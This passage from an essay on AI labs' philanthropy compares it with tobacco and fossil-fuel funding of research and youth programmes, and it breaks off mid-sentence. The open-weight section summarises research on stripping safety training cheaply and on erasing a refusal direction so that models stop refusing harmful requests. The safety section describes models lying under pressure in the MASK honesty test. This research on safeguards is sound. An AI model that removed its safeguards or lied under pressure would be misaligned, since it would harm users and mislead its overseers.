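| Cash to hosts | 400 × $10,000 | $4 million | 2.7% |
| Everything else | remainder | $61 million | 41% |

The last row has to cover benefits, relocation, training, CodePath's management, evaluation and possibly the credits. Anthropic hasn't published the split.

The 2.7% is an unfairly harsh measure of what the hosts get. With 1,000 fellows and 400 hosts, each host would have an average of 2.5 fellows, with combined salaries of $212,500. A better test is what the host would have done with that money. A food bank might have hired a driver. If so, the programme has given it something it values less than the cost, although the fellow might still build a scheduling system that nobody there would have thought to ask for.

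The hosts also differ in how much they need the help. StriveTogether, a network that helps young people towards better economic opportunities, is due to host two fellows. It already uses AI to analyse data on its programmes, and its chief executive, Jennifer Blatz, hopes the fellows will standardise that use across the network, which spans 27 states. The fellowship might speed this up, but StriveTogether had started using AI without it. An assessor should expect a larger effect at a small charity that has never used these tools.

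For the fellows, the gain is the difference between this job and the one they would otherwise have had. That could be large, because the programme is open to anyone over 18 who can legally work in the US and has under two years of full-time experience, with or without a degree. CodePath's chief executive, Michael Ellison, had long wanted to redesign AmeriCorps, the federal service programme, for the age of AI, according to *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). The Trump administration's heavy cuts to AmeriCorps in 2025 left a gap to fill.

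Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, objects more generally to AI companies' giving. She doubts that any of them will set aside enough profit to support everyone the technology affects, and she wants the public to decide what the companies owe. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Gamboa. Anthropic wasn't answering her directly, but it accepted part of her premise when it wrote in its announcement that companies building AI have a responsibility to invest in the workers who absorb the change. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that others, "whether that's public or private", could learn from the programme and build on it. Neither point settles who should decide how much is enough, but Claude Corps could be worth running even if DeVaan is right that the public should decide.

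Fellows learn to use Claude, and their hosts receive Claude credits. When the credits run out, a nonprofit that has built its donor records or case notes around Claude may have to either start paying or rebuild those systems. Anthropic plans to release some of the programme's technology openly, which would reduce this dependence if the technology also works with competitors' models.

The staggered start dates would make a good evaluation possible. The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026, with later cohorts in March and August 2027. Anthropic could assign suitable hosts to the March or August cohort by lottery and compare the two groups in the months between. Social Finance, the nonprofit measuring the results, is also designing the financial vehicle meant to expand the programme, so it has some interest in a favourable result. It could address this conflict by publishing which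 outcomes it will measure before the data come in.

### The National Academy for AI Instruction

In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction. Gecker (2025) reported in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* that Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. OpenAI's share includes $2 million of engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, so the combined $23 million comes to $57.50 a teacher.

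Tobacco companies' youth programmes are one reason to ask who writes company-funded lessons. At the academy, educators design and lead the training, and the unions own the material. In AFT's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation's classrooms?* (2026), academy instructor John Holleran said the companies have no part in developing course content. Company representatives sometimes visit to answer questions and gather feedback from teachers. Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) noted that the donors would gain a "wealth of information" about adapting their products to classrooms. They would otherwise have to pay for market research to get this information.

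The training covers safety and privacy as well as practical skills, and the AFT gives teachers its own guidelines on using technology in schools. Zarek Drozda, who runs a coalition for data science education, worried at the outset that the training would not go far enough. He wanted teachers to learn how the tools work and "when and why the tool might be wrong", as Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech's bottom line?* (2025) reported. An assessor could read the lessons, which the union promised to make as open as possible, to check whether they teach this.

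The money hasn't stopped the union from criticising AI in schools. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for restrictions on AI tools aimed at students (Sparks, 2026). She has also asked for federally organised research, without industry funding, on classroom technology. The union could still be less cautious about AI in its workshops than in its speeches.

It is harder to judge whether the academy steers teachers towards its donors' products. Before the academy opened, the technology critic Audrey Watters called it a "storefront" for Microsoft. Rob Weil of the AFT replied that developers can take part only if they accept training that favours no tool. A three-hour workshop in San Antonio supports Weil's account. About 50 educators there tried ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, two education tools and Gemini, which is made by Google, a company that isn't a donor. But Share My Lesson,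 the AFT's site for teaching materials, lists tools and learning paths from all three donors under "Partner resources".

Even training that favors no company's product expands the market for AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, and Anthropic has since launched Claude for Teachers (Education Week, 2026). A teacher who leaves a workshop keen on AI in general is a possible customer for both companies.

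The academy's headline target is a number of teachers trained, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has measured what they or their students learned. A basic study would test teachers before the course and again some months later on whether they can spot a chatbot's errors, and would compare them with teachers on a waiting list. It should also look at students' work, because a teacher can save an hour on lesson plans without the class learning any more.

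The case for additionality is reasonably good. Weingarten said the union approached the companies because nobody else was offering help, and a 2026 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found that nearly 70% of teachers had received no guidance on using AI for one-to-one teaching. Some teachers would have learned anyway, from their districts or from technology companies' free courses. But Alex Kotran, who runs the AI Education Project, pointed out that union backing removes a common obstacle, uncertainty over whether contract rules let teachers attend. A technology company's own course couldn't easily remove that uncertainty.

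The academy may have had its largest effect outside the classroom. In September 2026, Microsoft signed a 30-page agreement with it on AI products for schools. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the agreement bars Microsoft from training models on student or teacher data, apart from specific safety-related data, and bans chatbots that simulate personal relationships with students. Microsoft must also report data breaches within 72 hours. But it may still use data about how people use the tools to "improve products" once it has removed identifying details, and researchers have shown that AI can often re-identify people from such data. The AFT (2026) announced that Anthropic signed a binding agreement in November that covers thousands of schools.

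These agreements change what the companies do with their own products, so they belong under core commercial conduct. The academy gave the union a place to negotiate them, but an assessor shouldn't count the same privacy protections once as a result of the gift and again as good conduct.

### AlphaFold and open health data

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the strongest example of open research from an AI lab. AlphaFold 2 uses a protein's chemical sequence to predict its three-dimensional shape, and working out that shape by experiment can take months or years. In July 2021 DeepMind published the method and code and launched a database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later the database held over 200 million predicted structures, which any biologist could look up without paying DeepMind or asking its permission.

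DeepMind's credit for AlphaFold 2 still needs correcting. David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as the AlphaFold 2 paper, which suggests that others would have caught up within a few years. It doesn't prove that the breakthrough would have come in 2021 without DeepMind, because RoseTTAFold was less accurate and its designers had drawn on what DeepMind revealed at a conference in late 2020. If others would have caught up, DeepMind contributed the head start and the extra accuracy, and paid for running the model on 200 million proteins, which is still an enormous amount of good. Some of the credit also belongs to the public funders and laboratories behind the Protein Data Bank, the archive of experimental structures from which AlphaFold learned.

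DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including potential drugs. When it published the system in Nature in May 2024, it withheld the code. Scientists could use a website for non-commercial work, but they could make only a small number of predictions a day and choose from a limited set of small molecules. More than 1,000 people signed a letter complaining that others couldn't check or build on the results. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the technology to develop drugs. That November, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the trained parameters, still for non-commercial use. The same month, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, a comparable model that companies could use too.

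AlphaFold 2 was therefore a public-good contribution in nearly every respect, while the first release of AlphaFold 3 was closer to a free sample. Giving "AlphaFold" a single mark would hide this change.

The OpenAI Foundation's Public Data for Health programme funds the creation of data. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants to nonprofits and universities, about 0.1% of the foundation's stake at its original $130 billion valuation. They argue that some valuable datasets will never exist because no single institution has enough reason to fund them. If they are right, a programme designed to fund such datasets has high additionality.

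The case that the money changed what happened looks more convincing for some grants than for others. CTD Commons will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drug programmes and publish them so that later teams can learn from them. Companies usually keep these files private, and it's hard to think of a commercial buyer who would publish them. But the grant pays to find out whether this is possible, and it may not be. The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells and how patients' immune systems react, across hundreds of tumours. Alex Rubinsteyn, who works on the project, said that some of the gaps in knowledge might otherwise take decades to fill. His claim does address what would have happened without the grant, although he is a recipient of the money.

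OpenADMET, which is building open data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, had run prediction challenges before the announcement, so the foundation should get credit only for expanding the project. Better biological data could also benefit OpenAI's models, but that matters less here than with Claude credits because OpenAI's competitors can use the same data.

The AlphaFold database has been in use for years, while the Public Data for Health grants are at an early stage. An assessor could reasonably judge AlphaFold 2 by its results and the grants by their design, then reassess the grants when the datasets appear.

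### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release lets anyone download, run and alter a model's trained parameters. Researchers can then study the model's internals, which they can't do through a chat window. A university can run the model on private medical records without sending them to a company, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

The developer gives up control in return. It can't recall the model, cut off an abusive user or make everyone install a fix. The model's safeguards are also easy to remove. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes stripping the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

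*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both sides. It examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that each model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depended on a single pattern in its internal activity, and that erasing the pattern largely stopped the model from refusing. The work came out of a MATS stream whose mentor, Neel Nanda, works at Google DeepMind. It gave researchers important evidence of how shallow safety training can be, but it also gave anyone with the weights a way to undo that training with little computing power.

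Additionality applies to harms as well as benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and existing models. OpenAI tried this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The trained model fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3 and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI took these results as support for the release.

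The availability of similar open models lowers the estimated benefit of a release as well as the estimated harm. If researchers could already download a similar model for free, they gained little from another one. A lab can't fairly count existing open models when estimating the harm and ignore them when estimating the benefit.

Comparing each release only with the best model already freely available can hide the combined effect of many releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten successive releases makes the best freely available model 5% more capable at some dangerous task. Each developer can accurately call its own addition small, but together they have raised the capability by 63%. An assessor should therefore also compare a release with what was available a year or two earlier. Nobody can withdraw open weights after release, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence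 of safety for them than for a product the company can switch off.

### Safety research and "safetywashing"

Labs often support their claims about safety research with better scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as truthfulness or resistance to misuse. The additionality question is whether the safety work raised the scores or they would have risen anyway as models became more capable.

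Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this across dozens of models. They first gathered each model's results on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This single capability score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked it:

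capabilities correlation = correlation across models (capability score, safety benchmark score)

A correlation near 1 means more capable models nearly always do better on the safety test. A correlation near 0 means general capability is a poor predictor of the safety score, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse.

Many popular safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Resistance to jailbreaks and measures of social bias correlated with it much less. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally less safe. The choice of measure could also reverse the conclusion within one topic. Of two ways to score whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one tracked capability closely and the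 other barely did. Ren and colleagues used the word safetywashing for presenting general capability gains as safety progress.

The study suggests that a lab reporting a ten-point gain on a safety test should also say how much of that gain an equally capable model would have achieved without the new safety method. Only the rest is evidence that the research worked.

The finding covers models from 2024 and earlier, so the individual correlations may no longer hold. A correlation across models also doesn't show what caused a particular model to improve, and a new training method can raise a score that usually follows capability. A property can still be important when it correlates highly with capability. A medical chatbot that makes fewer false statements is safer for patients, whatever the reason. The objection is to crediting a safety team with the improvement, or funding it as safety research,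 when commercial pressure would have produced it anyway.

Some of the same researchers later built a test that avoids the problem by separating honesty from accuracy (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). They first asked a model neutrally what was true, then pressured it to say something else. A model that contradicted its earlier answer counted as dishonest, even if that answer was wrong. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a lab is less likely to improve its score on this test just by building a bigger model.

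## What tobacco companies' public programmes did

A programme can have large effects and still benefit its donor more than the people it is supposed to help. An assessor can check for this by comparing the programme's results with its stated purpose and with the donor's commercial interest. The cigarette industry is the best case to learn from because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Researchers have learned a good deal from these about what the companies wanted from their research institutes and youth campaigns.

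### The Council for Tobacco Research

By late 1953 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in patients and produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The main American cigarette companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. In it, the companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into it. The money went to a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades.

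A board of outside scientists reviewed ordinary applications to the council, much as a public funder would. Many of the resulting grants paid for basic research on cancer, genetics and the immune system. Some of this work was excellent, but little of it tested whether cigarettes caused disease. The companies' lawyers chose other studies without the board's approval and called them "special projects". The lawyers favoured research into possible causes of lung cancer and heart disease other than smoking, and scientists who might testify for the industry in court.

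In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the US government's racketeering case against the companies. She found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and had used the council to make the question seem still unresolved. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009, but dismissed the council from the case because the council had closed years before.

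Most of the scientists who took the council's money did not deceive anyone. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed them in 1989, and nearly all who replied agreed that smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases. Their grants still helped the companies, which could say that they were paying for research and that the science wasn't settled. An assessor who read only the published papers would have found little wrong, because the problem was in which questions the council funded and who chose them.

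Second-hand smoke posed a new threat to the companies because it gave governments a reason to ban smoking indoors. In the 1980s the companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which STOP, a campaign group that monitors the industry, describes as another body meant to establish doubt. The scientific literature on second-hand smoke was soon divided. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) looked at 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Reviews summarise other people's studies, so officials and journalists often read them instead of the studies themselves.

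| Authors of the review | Concluded "not harmful" | Did not | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

(29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65) = about 94

When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review, the odds ratio fell slightly, to 88.4. None of those factors predicted the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from about 16 to 477, because only two reviews by industry-linked authors found harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported the result as "88 times more likely", but that confuses odds with probability. Industry-linked authors were about seven times as likely as others to find no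 harm (94% against 13%).

The study doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, the industry put more sceptical articles into print, so the effect for readers was much the same. Readers also had little chance to take the funding into account, because about three-quarters of the reviews didn't disclose who had paid for them.

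### Two campaigns against teenage smoking

In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled their lawsuits against the cigarette companies for $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement closed the Council for Tobacco Research and created a charity, the American Legacy Foundation, to reduce smoking among young people and adults. In February 2000 the charity launched "truth", an advertising campaign in which rebellious teenagers attacked the companies over their marketing and the number of people their products killed.

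Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, already had a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke", which it had started in 1998. The campaign was part of a youth programme with a budget of around $100 million a year. The ads showed clean-cut teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke, but contained little about addiction or long-term disease.

*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's ads, using national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds. Interviewers spoke to 3,439 just before "truth" began and another 6,233 about ten months later. Over that time, agreement with several beliefs that "truth" promoted rose by between 6.6% and 26.4%, according to a summary in The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth*. Young people who had seen the Philip Morris ads were less likely than others to believe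 that cigarette companies lied about health risks, and more likely to be open to smoking.

Philip Morris could fairly have objected to the evaluation. Cheryl Healton, one of the evaluators, headed the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the other campaign. The companion report by Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) acknowledges that only about 52% of the people selected for each survey took part. Teenagers who already felt drawn to smoking may also have remembered the Philip Morris ads better.

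Two later studies dealt with some of these problems. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed 16,327 pupils from 2000 to 2002, though over half had left the study by the end. Among those who had no plans to smoke at the start, pupils who often recalled seeing "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely than those who rarely did to say later that they would smoke soon. However, they were no more likely to have started, and recalling the ads was associated with slightly stronger anti-smoking attitudes among pupils at low risk. One of the four researchers worked for the American Legacy Foundation.

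The same project began as an experiment in which some communities received extra "truth" advertising. The experiment found no significant difference in smoking between communities, so the published results rely on what individual pupils remembered. That weakens the evidence both for "truth" and against Philip Morris.

*Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) used television ratings, rather than teenagers' memories, to estimate how many company ads teenagers in each area had seen, and compared these estimates with a school survey of 103,172 students. Two federal health institutes and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded the study, not the campaigns' sponsors. The company ads aimed at teenagers generally did no good. Ads that urged parents to talk to their children about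 smoking looked worse. Among older students, each additional viewing of these ads was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month.

| Study | Exposure | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | "Think. Don't Smoke", medium recall | Expects to smoke soon | 1.47 |
| Davis and colleagues | "Think. Don't Smoke", high recall | Expects to smoke soon | 1.76 |
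| Davis and colleagues | "truth", high recall | Expects to smoke soon | 0.48 |
| Davis and colleagues | "truth", high recall | Has started smoking | 0.75 |
| Wakefield and colleagues | Each extra company ad for parents | Smoked in past 30 days | 1.12 |

The comparison group in the first four rows is students who had low recall of the same campaign. If 20% of students smoked, the 12% higher odds in the last figure would raise the share to only about 22%. Wakefield and colleagues couldn't rule out that the areas with more ads differed in some other way. The safest conclusion is that the companies' ads didn't reduce teenage smoking and may have increased it a little.

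Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, accepted in trial testimony that their aim was to delay smoking until the age of 18, when a smoker becomes a legal customer, according to researchers quoted in HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents*, drawing on research into industry documents, reports that companies counted media coverage and tracked their corporate image but didn't test whether their ads reduced youth smoking. The Philip Morris campaign may have improved that image. The advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a 2009 finding that young people who recalled the ads thought better of cigarette companies, and that this goodwill kept growing after the ads went off air.

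The e-cigarette maker JUUL repeated the pattern in 2018, when it offered schools its own prevention course. The lessons didn't adequately cover the harms of products like JUUL's or how marketing draws teenagers to them, and the company withdrew the course after a public backlash. Reviewers could check an AI company's literacy course in the same way, by seeing whether it covers the topics the company would rather leave out.

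Tobacco money doesn't always ruin what it pays for. Settlement payments from the cigarette companies also funded "truth", but the companies didn't control the ads. One of them, Lorillard, tried to change that by suing the American Legacy Foundation, the charity that ran the campaign, under a settlement clause that forbade the foundation to vilify the industry. The foundation won in Delaware's highest court in 2006.

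### The rule against tobacco giving

In 2008, the parties to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control adopted guidelines that treat the industry's good works as a problem in themselves, rather than judging each programme on its merits.

Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under the article's guidelines, public bodies should not enter partnerships with tobacco companies, endorse their socially responsible activities or accept their contributions. The guidelines exempt money a company owes under a legal settlement or a law, which would cover the funding for a campaign like "truth".

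Article 13 requires countries to ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship as far as their constitutions allow. The treaty defines sponsorship as any contribution with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, even indirectly, so a regulator doesn't have to prove what the company intended. Under the Article 13 guidelines, governments should ban tobacco companies' contributions to good causes as sponsorship, and ban publicity about them as advertising.

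The rule applies even to programmes that do good. A cigarette company that pays for flood relief may save lives, but a government that follows the guidelines has to find the money elsewhere. The argument for refusing the company's money is that officials can rarely tell at the time which programmes are sincere, and that even a sincere one makes the company more welcome in a health ministry. The guidelines don't bind countries the way the treaty does, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

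### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

A much more ambitious programme tested the rule in September 2017. Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight* (Meyer, 2017) noted that PMI was the foundation's only contributor. The foundation's president was Derek Yach, a former WHO official who had helped create the tobacco treaty. It was to fund research on ending smoking and help tobacco farmers find other crops.

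WHO refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International (PMI) funded, within weeks of its launch and advised governments to do the same. It cited the guidelines under Article 5.3 of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, and it also objected to PMI's other conduct. WHO (2017) said that a company committed to a smoke-free world would support taxes, graphic warnings and advertising bans, which were already known to reduce smoking. PMI was fighting these measures instead, and had spent about $24 million on a case against Uruguay, a country of fewer than four million people, over large health warnings and limits on misleading packaging.

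Yach replied that the foundation's bylaws kept PMI from influencing how it spent its money. Asked on South African television about a conflict of interest, he said he saw it "less as a conflict of interest than a confluence of interest". The idea behind this was serious. Hundreds of millions of people will go on smoking for years, and smoke does most of the damage, so moving them to less harmful nicotine products could save many lives. Trials have since given good evidence that e-cigarettes help some smokers quit, although PMI's main alternative is heated tobacco, for which the evidence is more limited. PMI also argued that if it stopped selling cigarettes, its customers would buy a rival's. Anthropic made a similar point about pausing AI development when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026.

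The terms of the gift made the foundation's independence hard to believe. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, from a University of Bath group that is critical of the industry, reports that an amended agreement in 2020 changed "free from influence" to "free from improper influence" and stated that the foundation could exchange information with PMI. Such exchanges might only have been ordinary contact between a charity and its donor, but the new wording required someone to decide which influence was proper.

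PMI's power to cut the payments probably mattered more than the wording:

| Year | Promised in 2017 | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 2019 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 2020 | $80 million | $45 million |
| 2021 | $80 million | $40 million |
| 2022 | $80 million | $17.5 million |
| 2023 | $80 million | $140 million |
| 2024 to 2029 | $480 million | $0 |
| Total | $960 million | $402.5 million |

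The foundation's tax returns, counted from 2017, show a slightly higher total of $407 million. By either figure, PMI paid about 42% of its pledge. When a donor can reduce its annual payments, a charity has a reason to avoid offending it, regardless of the charity's bylaws. Nobody has shown that PMI cut the money to punish the foundation.

The foundation's spending didn't fit its stated purpose very well either. It said it would concentrate on low- and middle-income countries. Between 2020 and 2022, organisations based there received an average of 8% of its funding each year, while those in the US, Britain and the European Union received 85%. Some organisations in the second group may have worked in poorer countries, so the 8% could understate the help those countries received. In 2018 the foundation also spent $7.6 million on communications. This kind of spending benefits a tobacco company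 if it brings the company's ideas into health debates under another name.

Some recipients decided that taking the money did them too much harm. The Bangladeshi development organisation BRAC announced in 2019 that it would return its grant, and the University of Cape Town stopped accepting new funds after its health scientists objected.

The arrangement ended in autumn 2023, when PMI paid a final grant of $122.5 million on top of that year's $17.5 million. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* says PMI terminated the agreement, whereas Tobacco Reporter's *Smoke-Free World Group Changes Name* says the foundation did. Cliff Douglas, who had spent years campaigning against the industry, reportedly negotiated the split before becoming the foundation's chief executive. In 2024 the foundation became Global Action to End Smoking and adopted a policy of refusing tobacco industry money.

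A lump sum is better than the old arrangement because PMI can no longer threaten to stop paying. But the charity's income still comes mainly from investments it bought with PMI's money, and its bylaws don't rule out taking more. In its *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024), WHO repeated its refusal and said that the charity's work still supported the industry's strategy. Any organisation in the charity's position would find that standard hard to meet, because it can change its leaders and policies but not where its endowment came from.

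### How far the comparison with AI holds

WHO's rule depends on facts about cigarettes that don't apply to AI. Tobacco kills up to half of the people who use it and don't quit, and no amount of smoking is safe. Anything that makes the companies more popular is therefore likely to do harm. AI products can also injure people, but biologists use AlphaFold to study diseases and millions of people get useful help from chatbots. A teacher who leaves a lab-funded workshop more enthusiastic about AI may be better off. A ban on all corporate giving by AI labs would prevent far more good than the tobacco rule does.

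Safety research also depends on the labs in a way that tobacco research never depended on Philip Morris. Scientists could buy cigarettes and test them, but nobody outside a lab can examine an unreleased model, or the internal workings of a closed one, unless the lab gives access. If outside researchers refused to cooperate, only the labs would be able to study their most powerful systems.

The companies' interests also differ. Philip Morris lost money when a smoker quit, unless the smoker moved to another of its products. Safety research often makes an AI lab's product easier to sell. The lab's commercial interest conflicts with the stated purpose of the research when a finding would reduce sales or delay a launch. Research on whether heavy users become emotionally dependent on chatbots, or on whether a company released a model too early, is much closer to the tobacco case. Mohamed and Moustafa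 Abdalla have compared the technology industry's academic funding with the tobacco industry's, and the comparison is most useful for subjects like these.

Judge Kessler could read decades of internal documents about what the tobacco companies knew and planned, but no court has made a comparable finding about an AI lab's giving. A programme that looks like the Council for Tobacco Research from outside may have been set up for quite different reasons. However, nobody outside the cigarette companies had those documents in 1954 either. An assessor shouldn't assume bad faith, but can ask for safeguards that would work even if the donor were acting in bad faith.

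The most useful safeguard is to take control of the money away from the donor. The cigarette companies paid for both "truth" and "Think. Don't Smoke" but ran only the second, and the evidence favours "truth". A lab that wants credit for funding independent research could make one irrevocable payment to a body with its own board and let that body choose the questions. Anthropic's fellows have much less freedom because they choose from the company's own project ideas, so an assessor should check which subjects that list leaves out.

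Philip Morris's youth campaign is also a good reason to ask whether a lab tracks what people learn from its courses or only the good publicity the courses bring.

WHO's comparison between PMI's gift and its lobbying can also be applied to AI labs, and it can count in a lab's favour as well as against it. A company that funds research on dangerous models and supports rules to make them safer is at least being consistent. If it pays for the research while fighting every rule that the findings would justify, an assessor has good reason to suspect that the programme exists to protect the company.

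## What fossil fuel money did in universities and museums

Fossil fuel companies are a harder case than cigarette companies because people need oil and gas to heat homes and move food. The harm from burning these fuels falls on the whole world over many decades. The companies have also paid for a lot of good science. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that six companies, with their foundations and allies, gave American universities at least $770 million between 2010 and 2020.

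### Stanford and Berkeley

Stanford University launched its Global Climate and Energy Project in December 2002 with commitments of $225 million. ExxonMobil promised $100 million, General Electric and Toyota $50 million each, and the oil services firm Schlumberger $25 million.

In 2007 BP agreed to put $500 million over ten years into a larger programme, the Energy Biosciences Institute. The University of California, Berkeley, ran it with a neighbouring national laboratory and the University of Illinois. Most of the work was on fuels made from plants. About $350 million was for open academic research, and the rest was for confidential work by BP staff in rented space in the same buildings.

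Washburn (2010), in *Big Oil Goes to College*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, had outside lawyers review both contracts.

| Contract term | Stanford project | Berkeley institute |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the governing body | One for each of the four sponsors, none for Stanford | Four for BP, four for the public institutions |
| Final approval of projects | The sponsors | Both sides, so either could block a project |
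| Independent peer review | Only if the sponsors asked for it | Not required |
| Longest publication delay | No limit stated | 90 days |
| Rights to inventions | Shared by Stanford and the sponsors, with no exclusivity after 2008 | BP had first option on an exclusive licence |

Berkeley originally proposed giving the academic side three of the five votes, but the academic side lost that majority in negotiations with BP. Academics did hold 11 of the 13 seats on the committee that shortlisted projects in 2010, but ten of those 11 were leading projects that BP was paying for. Berkeley answered that members left the room when the committee discussed their own proposals.

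The universities also objected to being judged on contracts alone. Graham Fleming, Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, said that university rules and customs governed the work as much as any contract did. Stanford's project director, Sally Benson, said that outside experts had reviewed every full-term project since the first awards. Washburn's lawyers replied that a voluntary practice can stop at any time. Washburn's report is good evidence of the powers the sponsors had, but it doesn't establish that they used them to change any results.

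Some of the research was clearly useful to people other than the sponsors. The Stanford project helped pay for a 2005 study by Cristina Archer and Mark Jacobson that mapped wind speeds around the world. They estimated that capturing about a fifth of the power available at windy sites would meet all of the world's energy demand, a finding that went against the commercial interests of ExxonMobil, a sponsor of the project. At the Berkeley institute, researchers engineered a yeast that ferments two kinds of plant sugar at once, which could make plant-based fuel cheaper to produce. The University of California, Davis had a similar contract with Chevron. The Los Angeles Times' *Group challenges independence of research contracts* (2010) reports that a Davis official said the money had paid for biofuels research that nobody else would have funded.

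The sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects. Researchers could not use the Stanford money to study climate change itself or its effects, which bothered critics who remembered ExxonMobil's long record of disputing the science. Benson defended limiting the money to basic research on new technology as the best use of a university's skills. BP chose biofuels before it invited universities to compete for its grant. The Council for Tobacco Research also steered scientists towards some questions and away from others, but research on cleaner energy at least addresses the harm that the sponsors' products cause.

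A company can also cut its research funding when its interests change. BP reduced its payments to the institute in 2015, around the time it was leaving the business of making fuel from grasses and crop waste. Shell became a sponsor two years later with $25 million over five years. The climate news outlet Drilled reports that Shell planned to "embed" its own scientists at Berkeley.

### Energy centres and natural gas

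University energy centres write reports for policymakers, and most of these never go through a journal's peer review. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Columbia University economists Almond, Du and Papp (2022) tested whether centres with fossil fuel donors wrote more favourably about gas. They collected reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada and sorted the centres by their main donors. Centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford had received especially large gifts from the industry.

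The economists extracted 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources and scored each one with VADER, a program that measures how positive a text sounds. The centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, which promotes it. Centres that depended less on the industry wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas.

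The study can't show that the money caused the difference. Gas companies may give to centres that already view gas favourably. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare each centre's reports before and after a gift arrived. Most centres don't publish the dates of their gifts, and only 23% of the reports from the three main centres between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged any funder.

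Jason Bordoff, who founded the Columbia centre, and Geoffrey Heal, another Columbia professor, published a detailed attack on the method. Bordoff has an obvious interest in the outcome, but several of the criticisms are easy to check. VADER looks up each word in a dictionary of positive and negative words, adds up the scores, and converts the total to a number between −1 and 1:

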